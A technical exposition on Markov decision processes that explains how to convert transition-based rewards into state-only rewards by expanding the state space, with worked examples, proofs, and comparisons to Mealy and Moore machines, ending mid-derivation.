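# Converting transition-based rewards into state-only rewards by expanding the state space

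## Three forms of reward function and why one would convert between them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions when what happens next depends partly on chance. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the usual framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The model represents the agent's goal as a reward, a number the agent receives at every step. The reward may depend on a whole transition (the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state it ended up in) or only on the current state.

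Many practical problems have transition-based rewards, while much of the theory and code is written for state-only rewards. The standard conversion enlarges the state to record how the agent got there, then defines the reward on the enlarged state. One of the two possible simplifications of a transition-based reward does not require this enlargement.

### The model

In this report, an MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward function, a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states. P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the agent lands in s' if it takes action a in state s, and it depends on nothing earlier than s and a. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this Markov property as a restriction on the state more than on the process, because the state has to include everything about the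 past that affects the future. This reading is useful here because enlarging a state means putting more of the past into it.

A run of the process is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Write r₀ for the reward that goes with the decision at time 0, r₁ for the one at time 1, and so forth. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the run,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

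At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, no return exceeds M/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The textbook section *Decision Processes* also interprets γ as the probability that the agent continues for another step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns the number t + 1 to the reward numbered t here, and notes that both conventions are widely used. The difference matters only when one moves a reward from one step to the next.

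A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. Two functions measure how good a policy is. Its state value, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. Its action value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π.

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of any other policy from every state. A finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy and may have several, all with the same values, written V(s) and Q(s,a) without a superscript. A policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, it picks only actions with the largest Q(s,a). Giving any probability to an action with a smaller Q(s,a) lowers the policy's expected return from that state.

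### The three forms

A transition-based reward has the form R(s,a,s'), a state-action reward R(s,a), and a state-only reward R(s). Any state-only reward is also a state-action reward that ignores the action, and any state-action reward is also a transition-based reward that ignores the next state, so only converting to fewer arguments takes work. With n states and m actions, a full reward table has n²m entries for R(s,a,s'), nm for R(s,a) and n for R(s).

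The optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For R(s,a,s') it is

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

for R(s,a) it is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr],$$

and for R(s) it is

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

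Each equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Fixing the action a and dropping the maximum from the right-hand side of each equation gives the corresponding Q(s,a).

The reward appears in a different place in each Bellman equation. R(s,a,s') is inside the sum over next states. R(s,a) is outside that sum but inside the maximum over actions. R(s) is outside both, so the agent's action can influence its next state but not its current reward, and this causes nearly all the difficulties with R(s).

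Even ordinary problems can need the three-argument form of reward. In a grid world from *Decision Processes*, a robot on a 10 × 10 board moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. If it bumps into the outer wall, it stays where it is and gets −1. It has therefore bumped if and only if it ends a step on the square where it began, so we need to know both the starting and final squares to tell whether the penalty is due.

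### Two states, two actions

Most of what follows needs only a much smaller example, with two states, Left and Right, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and move always takes it to the other state. The reward is 1 for moving from Left to Right and 0 for every other transition, and γ = 0.9.

Take the policy of always moving. From Left it collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so its return is

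$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{1}{0.19} \approx 5.263.$$

From Right, the agent first has to go back, which earns no reward, so the same stream of rewards begins one step later. The value of Right is therefore 0.9 × 5.263 ≈ 4.737.

We can check whether any other policy does better by comparing each action with its alternative, assuming that the agent always moves afterwards. Staying in Left earns 0 and the agent is still in Left one step later, so staying is worth 0.9 × 5.263 ≈ 4.737. Staying in Right is worth 0.9 × 4.737 ≈ 4.263.

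| State | Value of stay | Value of move |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.737 | 5.263 |
| Right | 4.263 | 4.737 |

Moving has the higher value in both rows, so 5.263 and 4.737 solve the Bellman equation. Since the equation has only one solution, V(Left) = 5.263 and V(Right) = 4.737. Always moving is the only optimal policy because staying is strictly worse in both states.

Because the moves are deterministic, the next state adds no information, so the state-action reward R(Left, move) = 1, with 0 elsewhere, describes the same problem. When the next state is random, removing it from the reward function takes one more operation.

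### Averaging over the next state

The operation is reward averaging: replace R(s,a,s') by its expected value over s',

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call this averaging "reward simplification" and illustrate it with a shop that can hold two units of a product. If the shelf is empty and the manager orders two units, the order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, or 8 in total. Each unit sold brings in 8. Customers want zero, one or two units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The number sold can be worked out from the stock left at the end of the period, so the reward for this state and action is −8, 0 or 8, depending on the next state. Weighting each reward by its probability and adding gives a state-action reward of 0.25 × (−8) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 0.

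Averaging leaves the expected return of every policy as it was. The proof is short. Fix a policy, which may be random and may even remember earlier states and actions. The policy, the starting distribution and the transition probabilities settle between them how likely the agent is to be in state s taking action a at time t, and swapping one reward function for the other changes none of those three things. Given that the agent is in s and takes a, the next state is s' with probability P(s'|s,a), so the expected reward at that moment is the sum of P(s'|s,a)R(s,a,s') over s'. That is exactly the averaged reward. The expected reward at time t is therefore the same in both problems. Multiply by γ to the power t and add over all t, and the expected returns agree too. (The rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so adding up expectations term by term is legitimate.)

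Nothing in the argument depends on where the run starts or on the first action, so V and Q come out the same for every policy, and the set of optimal policies does not change. One can also see this inside a single Bellman equation, where the sum over s' splits into an expected reward and an expected future value. The wall-bumping robot provides a check. In the second round of *Decision Processes*' calculation, with γ = 0.9, the robot stands on the right edge of the board next to a square worth 10 and chooses to go left. Three outcomes lead to squares currently worth −0.1, and one of the three is a bump. With the penalty attached to the transition, the value is

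$$0.7(0 + 0.9 \times 10) + 0.2(0 - 0.9 \times 0.1) + 0.1(-1 - 0.9 \times 0.1) = 6.173.$$

Averaging the penalty in advance gives the action a fixed reward of −0.1, and the total is again −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1) = 6.173.

Textbooks do this routinely and may not mention it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a can-collecting robot that can search while its battery is low. With probability β the battery lasts and the robot earns its usual search reward. With probability 1 − β the battery runs out, and the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. The chapter tabulates these as two separate transition rewards, but the Bellman equation for the low-battery state combines them into a single term, β times the search reward minus 3(1 − β).

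The three-argument reward is often already an average. The same chapter lets the reward be random even when the state, action and next state are fixed, and defines its three-argument reward as an expectation. *Decision Processes* also defines R(s,a,s') as an expected immediate reward from the outset.

If only the expected return matters, converting R(s,a,s') to R(s,a) requires no extra states. However, averaging over s' discards the spread of returns around their mean, and the averaged reward is correct only for the transition probabilities used to compute it.

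### Why R(s) needs more states

Going from R(s,a) to R(s) is another matter, and the two-state example is enough to show it. Let the rewards be any two numbers, R(Left) and R(Right), and ask for always moving to be the only optimal policy. In Left, the two actions are worth

$$Q(\text{Left},\text{move}) = R(\text{Left}) + 0.9\,V(\text{Right}), \qquad Q(\text{Left},\text{stay}) = R(\text{Left}) + 0.9\,V(\text{Left}).$$

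The agent collects R(Left) either way, so moving from Left is strictly better only if V(Right) is greater than V(Left). Likewise, moving from Right is strictly better only if V(Left) is greater than V(Right). These conditions can't both hold, so no state-only reward on these two states makes always moving the only optimal policy. The same contradiction arises for any discount factor above 0, not just 0.9, and at 0 the two actions tie.

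Both states offer the same choice of next state, so the best continuation has the same value from either, and V(Left) − V(Right) equals R(Left) − R(Right). If one state has a higher reward, the optimal policy is to go to that state and stay there. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including never moving. Always moving is therefore optimal only when all other policies are too.

If the 1 is put on Right, where the rewarded move ends, the agent goes to Right and stays there, collecting 1 at every step for a return of 10, whereas going back and forth would give it 5.263. Making the reward depend on the state the agent enters instead of the one it leaves doesn't help either, because in both states the agent would compare the same two options, "enter Left and continue" and "enter Right and continue", and prefer the same one.

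Averaging again, this time over actions, gives a state-only reward that works for a single fixed policy. Ma and Yu describe this method, which weights the reward of each action by the probability that the policy takes it. For the policy of always moving, the averaged rewards are 1 for Left and 0 for Right, and they give the correct values of 5.263 and 4.737. But an agent that is free to choose its actions under these rewards will stay in Left forever and collect 10, because the reward of 1 was calculated for an agent that always leaves Left. Averaging over next states avoids this problem because the probabilities P(s'|s,a) are the same whatever the agent decides, whereas the agent chooses the action probabilities. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues similarly that the two-argument reward is the right one for making decisions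 because the agent can affect rewards and transitions only through its actions.

In the example, R(Right) has the same value whether the agent has just arrived from Left or was already in Right, but only the arrival should be rewarded. A state-only reward can distinguish these cases only if the state includes some record of the last step.

### Who wants a state-only reward, and who uses which form

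Converting a transition-based reward to R(s) requires expanding the state space, while converting it to R(s,a) does not. The reason to use R(s) anyway is mostly that existing algorithms and code are written for it. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Making Complex Decisions* state the Bellman equation for R(s) and build value iteration on it, a procedure that starts with all values at zero and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Code written from those slides takes one reward per state, so it cannot accept a separate reward for each transition.

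Formulas can have the same restriction. Ma and Yu use Sobel's 1982 formula for the variance of the return under a fixed policy. The formula requires a deterministic reward for each state. They see a mismatch between theory and practice, because some methods require simple, deterministic rewards, while the problems people want to solve have rewards that depend on transitions and may also be random. A theorem whose proof assumes R(s) does not directly apply to a problem with R(s,a,s') until someone converts the problem.

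The literature does not use one form consistently, so readers have to check which one each source means. Schuurmans, in course notes at the University of Alberta, defines reward on states alone. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) allows all three forms and rules out only rewards that depend on history. *Reinforcement Learning for Learning of Dynamical Systems in Uncertain Environment* (2019), a tutorial, introduces the reward as R(s), mentions the other two forms, and then uses R(s,a,s') in its formal definition of an MDP. The Washington slides give the same definition twice, once with R(s,a) and once with R(s). The terminology can also mislead, since Ma and Yu use "state-based" to mean R(s,a).

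OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, uses all three forms on one page. It first describes reward as a number indicating to the agent how good or bad the current state of the world is, which is R(s). It then defines reward formally as R(s,a,s') and adds that people frequently simplify this to R(s) or R(s,a). Its Bellman equations use R(s,a), and the averaging argument justifies this change from the formal definition. The remark about simplifying is imprecise because it groups the change to R(s,a), which never affects expected return, with the change to R(s), which can rule out the behaviour the designer wanted.

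Sometimes the choice of form hardly matters. A familiar teaching example is a board four squares wide and three high, with a good exit worth +1, a bad exit worth −1 and a small penalty for everything else. Hahsler's course notes, *MDP*, attach these rewards to transitions, with +1 or −1 for entering an exit and −0.04 for any other move. The Washington slides attach them to states, with +1 or −1 for the exits and −1/25 (also −0.04) for every other square. Neither version discounts. A run of n moves that ends at the good exit earns 1 − 0.04(n − 1) in Hahsler's version and 1 − 0.04n on the slides, where the starting square also counts. The totals differ by 0.04 on every run that reaches an exit, whatever its length, so the ranking of those runs is the same in both versions. No new states are needed because the reward on this board depends only on which square the agent enters, whereas in the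 Left/Right example it also depends on where the agent came from.

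## Two ways to move a reward from transitions onto states

Two constructions make a state-only reward work in problems like the Left/Right example by adding states. The last-transition construction includes the latest transition in the state, so "in Right, having just moved from Left" and "in Right, having stayed there" become separate states with separate rewards. The intermediate-state construction keeps Left and Right as they are and adds a state in the middle of each transition, where the agent receives the reward before continuing.

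### The last-transition construction

In the expanded MDP, a state is a triple (u, b, s), where u is the previous state, b is the previous action and s is the current state. Only supported transitions, those with P(s|u,b) > 0, need a triple, because the others never happen. Each triple ending in s counts as a copy of s.

The actions stay the same. An agent that takes action a in a copy of s lands in a triple that begins with s and a:

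$$\hat P\bigl((s,a,s') \mid (u,b,s),\,a\bigr) = P(s' \mid s,a).$$

All other transition probabilities out of (u, b, s) under action a are zero. The right-hand side contains neither u nor b, so the agent faces the same probabilities from every copy of s. The reward is

$$\hat R(u,b,s) = R(u,b,s).$$

The two sides look identical, but on the left the triple is the name of a single state, which makes the new reward state-only.

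At time 0 there is no previous state or action to record, so the construction adds a state start(s) for each original state s. This new state is also a copy of s. It has a reward of 0 and the same starting probability that s had, and taking action a in it leads to (s, a, s') with probability P(s'|s,a).

Any policy π of the original MDP has a lifted version, which acts in every copy of s as π acts in s:

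$$\hat\pi(a \mid (u,b,s)) = \hat\pi(a \mid \text{start}(s)) = \pi(a \mid s).$$

The Left/Right example has four supported transitions and two original states, so its expanded MDP has six states.

| State | Reward | Stay leads to | Move leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| start(Left) | 0 | (Left, stay, Left) | (Left, move, Right) |
| (Left, stay, Left) | 0 | (Left, stay, Left) | (Left, move, Right) |
| (Right, move, Left) | 0 | (Left, stay, Left) | (Left, move, Right) |
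| start(Right) | 0 | (Right, stay, Right) | (Right, move, Left) |
| (Right, stay, Right) | 0 | (Right, stay, Right) | (Right, move, Left) |
| (Left, move, Right) | 1 | (Right, stay, Right) | (Right, move, Left) |

The three copies of Left behave alike, as do the three copies of Right, but one copy of Right now has a different reward from the other two. An agent that starts in Left and always moves passes through start(Left), (Left, move, Right), (Right, move, Left), (Left, move, Right) and so on. It collects 0, 1, 0, 1, where in the original MDP it collected 1, 0, 1, 0. The sequence is the same with an extra zero in front, because the agent now receives each reward on arrival, one step after the decision that earned it.

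Always moving is again the only optimal policy under these rewards. If the agent always moves, every copy of Left is worth 4.737, (Left, move, Right) is worth 5.263, and the other two copies of Right are worth 4.263. From a copy of Left, moving leads to a state worth 5.263 and staying leads to one worth 4.737. From a copy of Right, moving leads to a state worth 4.737 and staying leads to one worth 4.263. Moving is therefore strictly better in all six states.

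### Why matching runs have equal probability

Ma and Yu proved in 2018 that a slightly more general version of this construction preserves the distribution of returns. In their version, the reward can be random even when the state, action and next state are known, and a transition earns j with probability r(j|s,a,s'). Because the triple (s, a, s') no longer determines the reward, they add the reward to each expanded state, giving (s, a, s', j), and the agent collects j there.

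Ma and Yu's Theorem 4 states that for any finite MDP with a random, transition-based reward, there is a second MDP with a deterministic reward such that every policy of the first, randomised or not, has a counterpart in the second with the same distribution of returns. The theorem only states that the new reward has the form R(s,a), but the reward they construct doesn't depend on the action, so their proof gives a state-only reward.

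The proof has two steps. The first builds the second MDP and pairs up the runs. Take a run of the original MDP that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with actions a₀, a₁ and rewards j₀, j₁. Its counterpart is

$$\text{start}(s_0),\; a_0,\; (s_0,a_0,s_1,j_0),\; a_1,\; (s_1,a_1,s_2,j_1),\; \ldots$$

Nothing has gone missing, and one can read the original run straight off its counterpart, so the pairing is one to one.

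The second step shows by induction that paired runs are equally likely. With μ for the starting distribution, the original run has its first transition and first reward with probability

$$\mu(s_0)\,\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_1 \mid s_0,a_0)\,r(j_0 \mid s_0,a_0,s_1).$$

In the expanded MDP, the agent begins in start(s₀) with probability μ(s₀), and the lifted policy picks a₀ with probability π(a₀|s₀). Ma and Yu define the new transition probabilities so that the agent then reaches (s₀, a₀, s₁, j₀) with probability P(s₁|s₀,a₀) times r(j₀|s₀,a₀,s₁). The product of these probabilities equals the probability of the same s₀, a₀, s₁ and j₀ in the original MDP.

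Now suppose that the two runs are equally likely until just before the agent acts in sₙ. One more step multiplies the probability of the original run by the probabilities of the action under π, the next state and the reward. The counterpart's probability is multiplied by the same three factors and no others, because each expanded state determines its reward. The two runs therefore remain equally likely at any length.

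The whole sequence of rewards therefore has the same joint distribution in both MDPs, apart from the zero at the start, whereas reward averaging preserves only the expected reward at each step. Ma and Yu then divide every new reward by γ to offset the one-step delay, so each run has exactly the same return as its counterpart.

The set of possible rewards has to be finite, or the expanded MDP will have infinitely many states. A reward drawn from a normal distribution, for example, would need a separate state for every real number.

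### What the start states are for

An earlier version of the construction had no start states, which caused problems. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) works mainly with Markov reward processes. Fixing an MDP's policy gives such a process, which moves randomly between states and produces rewards but involves no decisions. If the policy is deterministic, the state determines the action, so a pair (x, y) of previous and current state is enough to determine the reward. Each original state then becomes a "router" that connects the pairs ending in it to the pairs beginning with it.

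The shop from the previous section shows what this looks like. Besides its order costs and sales, the shop pays a storage fee of 1 for each unit already on the shelf when the period begins. In their 2018 paper, Ma and Yu consider the policy of ordering two units when the shelf is empty, one when it holds one unit and none when it is full. The shelf then always holds two units when customers arrive, so whatever the stock was before, the period ends with 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The nine pairs have these rewards:

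| Stock before ordering | Ends with 0 | Ends with 1 | Ends with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | −7 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | −2 |

Each cell becomes a state, and its reward is a single number.

The process of pairs begins with the first transition already complete. It starts in the pair (x, y) with probability μ(x) times the probability of going from x to y. If the shop opens with an empty shelf, the process starts in (0, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 2) with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The first reward comes at time 0, so there is no delay and no need for a zero-reward state. For a fixed policy, this version is neater. In the finite-horizon problems that the 2016 paper studies, a run of N transitions becomes N pairs with N − 1 steps between them, and the reward of the last pair is added to any final payoff the problem has.

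The transformation causes difficulties when the policy has not yet been chosen. A corollary in the 2016 paper applies it to a whole MDP and gives (x, y) the starting probability μ(x)P(y|x,π₀(x)), where π₀ is the policy's rule for the first decision. If the manager fills the empty shelf on the first day, the three starting probabilities are those above, but if the manager orders nothing, the process is certain to start in (0, 0). The starting distribution should be part of the problem, but here it depends on π₀, which is part of the solution. An algorithm that receives this MDP therefore can't choose the first action, because whoever built the MDP has already chosen it.

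Pairs also no longer determine the reward. The shop can order zero, one or two units and still begin and end the period with an empty shelf, but the rewards are 0, 2 and 8 respectively. The single state (0, 0) can't have all three rewards, so the state must also include the previous action.

In 2018, Ma and Yu added one zero-reward state per original state so that the starting distribution would not depend on the policy. The agent makes its first decision inside the expanded MDP, but it receives its first real reward at time 1 instead of time 0.

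The extra states keep the returns correct. If the agent instead started in an arbitrary triple that ends in s, it would collect a reward at time 0 for a transition that never took place. This would add the same amount to every policy's return from that starting point, so the ranking of policies would not change, but the returns would be wrong. If no transition leads into s, there is no such triple to start in. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, reserve a similar start state for the empty history in their expansion for rewards that depend on longer stretches of the past.

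### Reward labels

The triple (u, b, s) contains more than the new MDP needs. An expanded state only has to determine the reward the agent collects there and the probabilities of what happens next under each action. Those probabilities depend only on s and the action. The previous state u and action b matter only because they determine the reward, so we can store the reward in their place.

The state then becomes a pair (j, s), where the reward label j is the amount earned on the last transition. Taking action a in (j, s) leads to

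$$\bigl(R(s,a,s'),\, s'\bigr) \quad\text{with probability } P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and the reward of (j, s) is simply j. For a random reward, the agent goes to (j', s') with probability P(s'|s,a) times r(j'|s,a,s'). A run can start in (0, s), so separate start states are unnecessary.

Two triples, (u, b, s) and (v, c, s), that have the same reward can be treated as one state without making any difference. Both end in s, so under any action a they lead to the same triples (s, a, s') with the same probabilities. An agent therefore has the same prospects from the next step on, whichever of the two it started in.

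The same reasoning applies to the four-part states (s, a, s', j) in Ma and Yu's theorem. The entries s and a are unnecessary once the state includes j. Their proof also works with (j, s') alone, because a run is a sequence of states and actions, and one can still recover it from the sequence of current states, actions and labels.

The Left/Right example needs only three labelled states:

| State | Reward | Stay leads to | Move leads to |
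|---|---|---|---|
| (0, Left) | 0 | (0, Left) | (1, Right) |
| (0, Right) | 0 | (0, Right) | (0, Left) |
| (1, Right) | 1 | (0, Right) | (0, Left) |

There is no state (1, Left) because no transition into Left gives any reward. The two copies of Right have the same outgoing transitions and differ only in their rewards.

Full triples may be more convenient for anyone who expects to try several reward functions on the same environment, despite the larger state space. Labels are specific to one reward function, so if a designer decides that moving from Right to Left should earn 0.5, the set of states has to change. With triples, the designer changes one number and leaves the states and transition probabilities alone.

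### The same idea in automata and Markov chains

The outputs of a finite-state machine are a deterministic version of reward labels. The machine reads input symbols one at a time, changes state and produces output. In a Mealy machine, which George Mealy described in 1955, the output depends on the current state and the input, so a diagram shows it on the arrows between states. In a Moore machine, which Edward Moore described in 1956, the output depends only on the state, so a diagram shows it inside the states. According to *Moore machines* (2002), which credits Hopcroft and Ullman's 1979 textbook, both types can perform the same translations from input to output.

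If we read actions as inputs and rewards as outputs, a transition-based reward corresponds to a Mealy machine and a state-only reward to a Moore machine. Gorla (2020), in *Equivalence between Mealy and Moore models*, converts a Mealy machine by pairing each state q with an output c, which becomes the output of the new state (q, c). On input a, the new machine moves from (q, c) to the pair containing the old machine's next state and its output on that step. Gorla points out that the transitions depend only on q and the input, and reward labels work for the same reason.

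Gorla starts the new machine in (q₀, b), where q₀ is the old machine's starting state and b is any output symbol. The new machine therefore produces b followed by everything the old machine would have produced. The proof is by induction on the length of the input, much like the second step of Ma and Yu's proof. Gorla counts a Mealy machine and a Moore machine as equivalent if their outputs differ only in the Moore machine's first symbol. This definition is too loose for an MDP with discounting, because a reward that arrives a step later is worth less.

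Gorla's example is a machine that reads a binary number digit by digit and outputs the remainder on division by 4, which is the number's last two digits. The Mealy version has two states, one for each possible last digit. Pairing them with the four outputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 gives eight states, but the output must end in the last digit read, so the machine never enters four of them, just as the agent never enters (1, Left).

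Gorla converts a Moore machine to a Mealy machine without adding states by putting each state's output on every arrow leading into it. Rewards can likewise be moved from states to transitions without adding states, but moving them from transitions to states may require new ones.

The comparison isn't exact, because an input determines a finite-state machine's next state, while an action usually doesn't determine an MDP's. Markov chains are a closer match because they are random processes, with a next state that depends only on the current one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) convert a random sequence whose next value depends on the last k values into a Markov chain by treating those k values together as one state. The chain's first state exists only at time k − 1, once k values have occurred, and the notes suggest shifting the starting time to match. The 2016 process of pairs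 begins the same way, with k = 2. However, the MIT notes enlarge the state because the original sequence isn't Markov, whereas an MDP already is, and only its reward requires the extra memory.

The expanded process in Kemeny and Snell's *Finite Markov Chains* (1976) is the same kind of construction. They also shrink the state space. If we care only about what a chain does before it settles into some final group of states, they lump that group into one state.

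### The intermediate-state construction

The agent doesn't need to remember how it reached s' if it receives the reward in an intermediate state between s and s'. This is the usual solution to an exercise in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which appears on aimacode, the book's companion site. The exercise asks the reader to convert an MDP with reward R(s,a,s') into one with reward R(s,a), so that the optimal policies correspond exactly, and then to go from R(s,a) to R(s).

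The expanded MDP keeps every original state and adds a state pre(s,a,s') for each supported transition. Taking action a in s leads to pre(s,a,s') with probability P(s'|s,a). The added state's only action, "continue", always leads to s'. Since s' is already determined when the agent reaches pre(s,a,s'), the transition's reward is fixed and the agent can receive it there, while the original states give zero reward.

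Every original step now takes two, so the discount factor has to change as well. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, finds the right values by writing out two steps of the new Bellman equation and comparing the result with the original one. Let g be the new discount factor and x(s,a,s') the reward in pre(s,a,s'), both still unknown, and let V̂ be the optimal value in the expanded MDP. Then

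$$\hat V(s) = g \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(\text{pre}(s,a,s')),$$

$$\hat V(\text{pre}(s,a,s')) = x(s,a,s') + g\,\hat V(s').$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\hat V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[g\,x(s,a,s') + g^2\,\hat V(s')\bigr].$$

The original Bellman equation has R(s,a,s') + γV(s') inside the brackets. The two match if g² = γ and g·x(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s'), and therefore

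$$g = \sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad x(s,a,s') = \frac{R(s,a,s')}{\sqrt{\gamma}}.$$

The Bellman equation has only one solution, so each original state has the same optimal value as before. (The division requires γ to be above 0.)

The same calculation works along a single run, without any averaging. The decision that the agent used to make at time t now comes at time 2t, and the payment for it comes at time 2t + 1. Its contribution to the return is

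$$\bigl(\sqrt{\gamma}\bigr)^{2t+1} \cdot \frac{R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^t\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

exactly what it was in the original MDP. Every run keeps its return. Leaving the discount factor at γ would be a real mistake, since each decision would then count γ² times as much as the one before it.

The exercise calls for this conversion only to obtain R(s,a), but the result is already state-only. The reward in an original state is 0 whatever the agent does, and an intermediate state has only one action, so no reward in the new MDP depends on a choice of action. Reward averaging would answer the first half of the exercise without any new states, but with intermediate states the agent collects the actual reward of each transition instead of the mean.

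In this form, the Left/Right example has a new discount factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949, and its one nonzero reward is 1/√0.9 ≈ 1.054.

| State | Reward | Where the actions lead | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | stay: pre(Left, stay, Left); move: pre(Left, move, Right) | 5.263 |
| Right | 0 | stay: pre(Right, stay, Right); move: pre(Right, move, Left) | 4.737 |
| pre(Left, stay, Left) | 0 | continue: Left | 4.993 |
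| pre(Left, move, Right) | 1.054 | continue: Right | 5.548 |
| pre(Right, stay, Right) | 0 | continue: Right | 4.494 |
| pre(Right, move, Left) | 0 | continue: Left | 4.993 |

Left and Right keep their original values, 5.263 and 4.737. An agent that starts in Left and always moves collects 1.054 at times 1, 5, 9 and so on. The reward at time 1 contributes 0.949 × 1.054 = 1 to the return, and the one at time 5 contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the total over all times is 5.263.

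Some software requires every action to be available in every state. In that case, stay and move can both do what "continue" does in the four intermediate states, so the agent's choice there makes no difference.

### One intermediate state for each state and action

A reward of the form R(s,a) doesn't depend on the next state, so the agent can collect it before that state is determined. One intermediate state, post(s,a), is enough for each state-action pair. Taking action a in s always leads to post(s,a), where the agent collects R(s,a)/√γ. The only action available there leads to s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The discount factor is √γ, as before.

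The algebra is nearly the same. The two Bellman equations are

$$\hat V(s) = \sqrt{\gamma}\,\max_a \hat V(\text{post}(s,a)),$$

$$\hat V(\text{post}(s,a)) = \frac{R(s,a)}{\sqrt{\gamma}} + \sqrt{\gamma}\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s'),$$

and together they give

$$\hat V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')\Bigr],$$

which is the original equation for R(s,a). The value of post(s,a) is Q(s,a)/√γ, so anyone who solves the expanded MDP gets the original action values almost for free. Busa leaves this half of the exercise to the reader, noting only that it follows the same principle.

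The shop example shows how the two versions differ. Ma and Yu use a discount factor of 0.95 there, whose square root is about 0.975. Suppose the shelf is empty and the manager orders two units. With pre(s,a,s'), there are three possible intermediate states, with rewards of −8.21, 0 and 8.21 for selling none, one or both units. With post(s,a), we first average the reward over the next state, and the manager passes through a single state with a reward of 0. The expected return is the same in both versions, but a manager who wants to know how bad an unlucky week could be needs the three separate states.

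Reinforcement learning has a related idea called the post-decision state. A homework set from UC Berkeley (2018) considers MDPs whose rewards have the form R(s,a) and whose transition probabilities depend on the state and action only through some function f(s,a). In the shop, f could be the stock after the order arrives and before any customers come in. A stock of two can result from ordering two units with none on the shelf, one with one on the shelf, or none with two on the shelf. Sales then have the same distribution in all three cases, so one post-decision state is enough to predict the next state. It isn't enough for a state-only reward, because the order costs and storage fees differ and the averaged rewards are 0, 1 and 6. That is why the construction keeps a state for each pair (s, a).

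### The constructions side by side

The state (s, a, s') in the last-transition construction and the state pre(s,a,s') in the intermediate-state construction hold the same information and exist for the same set of transitions. In (s, a, s'), the agent has already arrived in s' and chooses its next action, whereas in pre(s,a,s') it has no choice to make and moves on to s', where it chooses without any record of the last step. If we let the agent choose its next action in pre(s,a,s') and removed the extra step to s', we would get the last-transition construction, with the original states remaining as start states.

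| Construction | What a state stores | Clock | Discount factor | Reward paid | Where the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-transition | Previous state, previous action and current state, or the current state alone at the start | One step per decision | γ | R(s,a,s'), or R(s,a,s')/γ to correct for the delay | In every state |
| Last-transition with reward labels | Last reward and current state | One step per decision | γ | The label, or the label divided by γ | In every state |
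| Intermediate-state, pre(s,a,s') | The original state, or the transition under way | Two steps per decision | √γ | R(s,a,s')/√γ | Only in the original states |
| Intermediate-state, post(s,a) | The original state, or the state and action just chosen | Two steps per decision | √γ | R(s,a)/√γ | Only in the original states |

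## The one-step delay in payment and what discounting does to it

In the last-transition construction, the agent receives each reward one step after the decision that earned it, so discounting reduces the reward's value. If the run never ends and γ is a constant above 0, the delay multiplies every reward by an extra factor of γ, which dividing the rewards by γ corrects. The delay can distort the agent's objective when the run ends, when γ is 0, when only some rewards arrive late, or when the discount isn't exponential.

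### How returns and action values change

Let x be an expanded state whose current state is s, and let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards for the decisions the agent makes from s onwards. In x, the agent first collects R̂(x), the reward for the transition that brought it to s. It then collects r₀ at time 1, r₁ at time 2 and so on. If this run has return G in the original MDP, its return in the expanded MDP is

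$$\hat G = \hat R(x) + \gamma r_0 + \gamma^2 r_1 + \cdots = \hat R(x) + \gamma G.$$

The optimal action values obey the same rule:

$$\hat Q(x,a) = \hat R(x) + \gamma\,Q(s,a).$$

To prove this, start from the Bellman equation of the expanded MDP,

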